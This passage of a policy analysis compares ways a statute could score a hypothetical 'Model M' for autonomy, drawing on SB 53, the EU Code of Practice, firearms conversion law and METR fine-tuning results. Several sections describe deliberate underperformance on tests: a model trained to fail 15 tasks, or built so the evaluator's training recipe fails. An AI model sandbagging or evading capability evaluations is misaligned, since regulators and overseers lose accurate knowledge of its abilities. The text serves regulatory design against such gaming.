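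California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of that gap. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, but the total includes those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This wording treats a modified model as a version of the old one, but the law sets no figure for "substantially". The reporting duty applies only when the developer deploys the modified version, so it wouldn't cover an evaluator's copy.

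Before later amendments, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. It would therefore have covered some models that got their abilities from a frontier model but had different weights. But neither state's law classifies a model by the score it gets after someone else has trained it.

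### What US firearms law does with easy conversion

Firearms law has dealt for decades with objects that aren't yet restricted weapons but could soon become them. The National Firearms Act defines a machine gun to include a weapon that "can be readily restored" to fire automatically. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. Both phrases resemble "can easily be modified to exhibit" in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

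Courts had to decide how much work "readily" allows. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a gun was readily restorable even though the job would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In 1980, another federal court held that weapons were not readily restorable when the work needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that turned this case law into eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, how much of the object has to change, and whether the process would damage it. The rule also applied the Gun Control Act to some parts kits and to some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts of a gun that hold the firing mechanism.

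Manufacturers and gun owners challenged those two applications. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Gorsuch's opinion relied partly on the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which a person who had never seen it before made into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid in every application, so one clear example on each point was enough to defeat them. The Court left open whether some kits might be too incomplete or too difficult to assemble to count as weapons.

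The comparison with fine-tuning is strongest in how evidence is used. Assembling the gun was evidence of how easily a buyer could turn the box of parts into a gun, and nobody needed to prove that the two were the same object. The trained copy of M can be evidence in the same way. If a statute covers models that are easy to make autonomous, the developer gains little by proving that the trained copy is legally a new model.

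ATF's factors also apply fairly well to fine-tuning. An evaluator could record how long it took, what skills, data and processors it needed, and what it cost. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, which parallels the damage factor. The rule excluded raw castings and similar articles that weren't yet recognisable as unfinished gun parts. A newly initialised model with random weights is in much the same position, so a similar exclusion would address the objection that almost any model would pass with enough training.

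The wording of a statute limits how far the comparison can go. Congress wrote "may readily be converted" into the definition of a firearm. It did not use those words for frames and receivers, but the Court still held that those terms could include some unfinished ones, because people often use the name of a manufactured object for one that is nearly complete, just as an author may call an unfinished manuscript a novel. That reasoning would be much weaker for a law that only restricts "autonomous" models, because the word describes how a system behaves rather than naming an object. The comparison is also limited because M is a finished product with many uses, whereas the kit was for making a gun.

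A tester knows that a gun conversion has succeeded when the gun fires, but M already completes 38 tasks out of 100 before any training, and the legislature chose the number at which it counts as autonomous. Each kit also makes only one gun, while a person who fine-tunes a stolen copy of M can give the result to thousands of others, who need no skill in training models. This is a reason to set a lower bar for "easily" in AI law than in firearms law. M will also become easier to convert as new datasets and training methods come out, while a gun kit stays about as hard to assemble.

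## Rules a statute could adopt, compared on one model

A legislature can avoid much of the argument over whether Model M and its trained copy are the same system by specifying in the statute which score counts and how the evaluator must obtain it. Existing rules do this only partly. The EU's Code of Practice calls for thorough elicitation by developers and names fine-tuning as one method, while the US state laws on frontier models leave the method largely to the developer.

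### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, put the rules for evaluating the most advanced models into five short appendices:

- **Appendix 3.1** requires evaluations to be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate accuracy. One is to keep test data out of training by using train-test splits and respecting canary strings, which are markers that identify test material.
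- **Appendix 3.2** requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception, such as sandbagging. It gives fine-tuning as an example, along with scaffolding, tools, prompts and extra computing power during the test. The elicitation must at least match what relevant misuse actors could do and how customers are likely to use the model.
- **Appendix 3.3** has developers test their safety measures under attack, including attacks that use fine-tuning.
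- **Appendix 3.4** covers staff and resources. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and it lists access to gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, among the kinds evaluators may need.
- **Appendix 3.5** requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already accepted as safe and for developers who search early and find nobody qualified.

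The Code defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". This covers abilities M would show only after training, if someone is likely to train it that way. The definition therefore favours the regulator in the dispute over whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one.

A signatory would also struggle to justify skipping fine-tuning because its competitors skip it, since the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond the practices that developers generally accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But because fine-tuning is only an example, a signatory could still argue that good scaffolding and prompts had already brought out M's full ability.

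The appendices don't specify the training data, the amount of training, or how closely practice tasks may resemble test tasks. The duty to match misuse actors gives some indication of the amount, but the developer writes the risk scenarios that determine who those actors are. A developer that imagines a lone amateur will do much less fine-tuning than one that imagines a well-funded criminal group. For autonomy, there may be no misuse actor to match, because one of the four risks that every signatory must assess is loss of control, where the danger can come from the model itself.

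Signatories must also apply a *safety margin* when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the Code doesn't say how large it should be. A developer that follows the Code therefore elicits as well as it can and then adds a margin for whatever it missed.

### What the European Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still meet the AI Act's duties, including the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it can choose another way to show that it complies.

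Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also test models itself to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when a developer's information is not enough (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*).

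Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights and for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which helps keep test tasks secret. The article on access doesn't mention fine-tuning, but an evaluator with the weights could fine-tune the model. The developer may not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

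In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act. M's score of 57 wouldn't be enough, since the Act has no pass mark for autonomy. The Commission would have to identify a breach, such as an inadequate evaluation by the developer.

Staffing limits what it can do. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

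### What US laws leave to developers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarise the assessment results and say how involved outside evaluators were. The law sets no standard for how developers elicit a model's capabilities in these assessments, so a developer could test M only as supplied and still comply.

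The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If M's developer knew that light training raised M's score from 38 tasks to 57 and published only the lower score as evidence of safety, the state might have a case. An exception protects good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had never tried the training would be in a stronger position than one that had, which gives developers a perverse incentive not to try it.

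Illinois enacted a similar law on 6 July 2026 and added an annual independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Under a pre-signing version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own framework. If the framework promised fine-tuning, the auditor could check whether it was done, but could not fault a developer that had made no such promise for skipping it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized", so New York's RAISE Act probably leaves a similar gap.

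If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act without settling the question of fine-tuning, the regulator in charge of evaluations would have to settle it. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies would make fine-tuning easier to arrange, because the evaluators would work where the model's weights are kept.

### Five rules applied to Model M

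A statute could have the evaluator score M as supplied. It could instead allow only general agentic fine-tuning, or allow task-specific fine-tuning but require the test to use different task families. It could also require training up to a fixed cap, or replace training with a safety margin added to the as-supplied score. The table applies each rule to M, with the pass mark still at 50 tasks out of 100, assuming that M reaches 49 after $5,000 of task-specific training and 57 after about $21,000. The two safety margins come from a 2024 METR study.

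| Rule | Score that counts | Status of M |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 38 | Not autonomous |
| General agentic fine-tuning only | 46 | Not autonomous |
| Task-specific fine-tuning, test families held out | 57 | Autonomous |
| Required training, cap of $5,000 | 49 | Not autonomous |
| Required training, cap of $25,000 | 57 | Autonomous |
| Safety margin of 8 points, no training | 46 | Not autonomous |
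| Safety margin of 26 points, no training | 64 | Autonomous |

A legislature that chose a cap or a margin would therefore have decided very little about M until it also chose the figure.

### Scoring the model as supplied

This rule gives a developer the most certainty. The developer can run similar tasks before submitting M and learn roughly how the law will classify it, and the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill at training models. The test also takes little work, since it requires only 100 runs and sorting out spurious failures. On appeal, the developer couldn't argue that the evaluator had tested a different system.

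This rule is likely to err by leaving M unrestricted even though someone could make it autonomous for about $21,000. If the statute covers models that are easy to modify, the as-supplied score is no evidence for half of what the regulator has to prove. Developers can also game the rule easily, by postponing agentic training until after the test or by sandbagging. If M's developer trained it to fail 15 of the tasks it could otherwise complete, M would score 23, and the rule includes no step that would recover the missing 15.

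These weaknesses matter less if the law restricts only the sale of autonomous products, but the regulator would still need a separate check for sandbagging. That check would probably involve some fine-tuning, though its result wouldn't count as the score.

### Allowing only general agentic fine-tuning

General training removes failures that have little to do with ability, such as stopping to ask for permission, without giving M practice at the work in the test. If an evaluator trained M to fill in forms, a developer would find it hard to claim that this had taught M to repair software. The regulator could prepare a single dataset for all models, which spreads the cost.

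The dataset could even be public. A developer that trained M on it beforehand would gain nothing, because the model it submitted would score about 46. A developer could more easily game the rule by making M fail only at the kinds of task in the test, since general training may not undo that. Even if the developer is honest, the rule leaves M four tasks short of the threshold, though practice on more relevant tasks would take it past.

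The parties to an appeal would probably dispute what "general" means. If a practice errand involves correcting a spreadsheet formula, the developer could call it software repair while the evaluator calls it office work. The statute could settle this by excluding from training every domain that appears in the test, but a good test of general autonomy should cover many domains, and each added domain would leave less to train on. With a broad test, the statute would have to separate practice from testing by task family instead, which would be close to allowing task-specific training.

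### Allowing task-specific fine-tuning

A person who wants M to repair software unattended will train it on software repair. This rule comes closest to that practice, and it best protects against a developer that has made M fail at selected kinds of task.

The corresponding danger is that the evaluator teaches M something new and the law then restricts M for it. If the statute allows training but sets no limit, a regulator that wants to restrict M can keep trying new data until M passes the autonomy test, and one that wants to protect a national champion can train it only a token amount. The rule needs a training recipe that the regulator fixes before it sees any scores.

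It is also the most expensive rule to prepare for, because the regulator needs separate families of long tasks for practice, development and the test, and must draw on the same experts to write all three.

On appeal, the developer could argue that the trained copy is a different system, that some practice tasks were too close to the test, or that chance could explain a score of 57 when the threshold is 50. Clear wording in the statute would deal with the first argument. The second is harder to settle, because the developer can't check for near-duplicates without seeing the secret tasks.

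The EU's procedure for fines offers a partial solution. The European Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. It shows the developer a redacted version of the documents mentioned in those findings. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under strict confidentiality terms. An autonomy statute could let such experts compare the practice tasks with the test tasks. The statute would have to grant this access expressly, because the EU procedure excludes the Commission's own internal documents, and test tasks might count as internal.

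### Requiring training up to a fixed cap

A cap on fine-tuning replaces the word "easily" with a number, which the legislature chooses before anyone knows which models will pass under it. The evaluator must do the full amount of fine-tuning unless M clearly passes sooner, so it can't stop early for a favoured company or exceed the cap for an unpopular one.

The Code's security rules contain a figure that a legislature might borrow. Samwald and colleagues say developers should protect their weights against outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That budget is for theft rather than training, but a group that spent €1 million to steal M would presumably spend a good deal to make it more useful. M would pass the threshold well within that budget.

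If a low cap errs, it will probably miss a model that needs slightly more training. M scores 49 at $5,000, which could reasonably relieve a developer and worry a regulator. A high cap could restrict models that few people would ever pay to improve.

A developer that knew the recipe could try to build M so that this training fails while other training works. Keeping the recipe secret until the developer submits M would make this harder, and so would having a second recipe ready. If every kind of training that $25,000 could buy failed on M, the developer would have achieved much of the law's purpose, and M should stay below the threshold.

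The rule should hold up fairly well on appeal because the legislature, not the evaluator, sets the cap. The developer's better arguments would be that the evaluator applied the rule incorrectly, such as by exceeding the cap or using forbidden data. The evaluator could use complete training logs to answer most of those arguments.

### Adding a safety margin instead of training

Training can bring out only what the evaluator thinks to try, whereas a margin can allow for methods that nobody has tried yet. A margin also works when the evaluator has no access to the weights, but its size is hard to choose.

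In 2024 METR tried to measure how much a model's agentic ability could rise after its main training. It ran agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks from 12 families. It first compared versions of GPT-4 with almost the same scaffolding. The raw model completed 5% of the tasks (±2), and the June 2023 release completed 30% (±6). METR estimates that OpenAI's own further training added 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

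METR then kept the June release and tried to improve the agent around it. It rewrote the prompts and added better tools. It also used 8,947 human ratings to train a second model, which chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38% (±6), a gain that was not statistically significant.

The 26-point gain is for a model that has had no training in following instructions or acting as an agent, and the 8-point gain is for one whose developer has already done that training competently. M is a finished product, so 8 points is the better starting estimate, but METR expected substantial room for further improvement. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which allowed only supervised fine-tuning. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score, so the study is weak evidence about eight-hour tasks. The 26 points might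 be too high, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model.

Gains were no steadier in later experiments, which used other tasks and methods. They ranged from almost nothing for gpt-oss on hacking challenges to 42 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on software repair. If a statute set a margin large enough to cover that 42-point gain, it would class a model as autonomous for completing only 8 of the 100 tasks.

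Adding points can also give impossible results near the top of the scale, where a model that completes 80% of tasks would end up at 106% with the larger margin. Multiplying the odds of success avoids this. GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30% multiplied its odds by about eight, and the same multiplication would take M from 38% to 83%, whereas adding points would take it to 64%. For the smaller gain, the two methods give almost the same answer for M, about 47% and 46%, but because they differ so much for the larger one, a statute would need to specify the method as well as the size of the margin.

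For any one test, adding a fixed margin has the same effect as lowering the pass mark. With a margin of 12 points, M would need only the 38 tasks it already completes. The developer could complain on appeal that the regulator had restricted M because of how other companies' models responded to training. A legislature could answer this complaint by making the margin a presumption. If M's score plus a 20-point margin exceeded 50, the law would treat M as autonomous unless the developer asked for a test with actual training. M would score 57 on that test and still be classed as autonomous, but a model with as little left to gain from training as gpt-oss could avoid that classification. The regulator would pay for training only in disputed cases.

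The presumption wouldn't prevent cheating. The version of M that deliberately fails 15 tasks would score 23, or 43 with the margin, and its developer would have no reason to ask for anything further. The regulator would therefore still need to train a sample of the models that score below the threshold.

### Publishing both scores

A statute can use more than one score if its duties address different dangers. It could use M's as-supplied score of 38 to determine what the developer may sell, and M's trained score of 57 to determine how the developer must guard the weights, whether it may release them openly, and how closely it must screen customers who want to fine-tune M. M would stay on sale through the developer's website, but nobody could download it.

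The Code (Samwald et al.) already has elements of this. Under it, developers fit their safety measures to the way they release a model, and compare the risks of the protected model with those of the fully elicited one. They don't have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

The main advantage is that mistakes do less harm. If the 57 overstates what M could easily become, the developer has paid for security it didn't need and lost the chance of an open release, but it keeps its product. An appeal would also be narrower, since the developer would need to contest only the duties attached to the score it disputes.

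The evaluator would have to run the full test twice, for a total of 200 long tasks. The developer would still benefit from a low as-supplied score, so the evaluator would still need to check for sandbagging. If both scores were published, thieves could use a large gap between them to identify models worth stealing. The regulator could publish the scores and keep the fine-tuning recipe secret, or publish only M's legal status under each score.

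Two scores are much less useful if the law prohibits building autonomous systems at all, as Aguirre proposes. Such a law would have only one consequence, so the legislature would have to decide which score triggers it. If it chose the as-supplied score, building and keeping M would be legal, even though M could be fine-tuned into a version the law forbids for $21,000.
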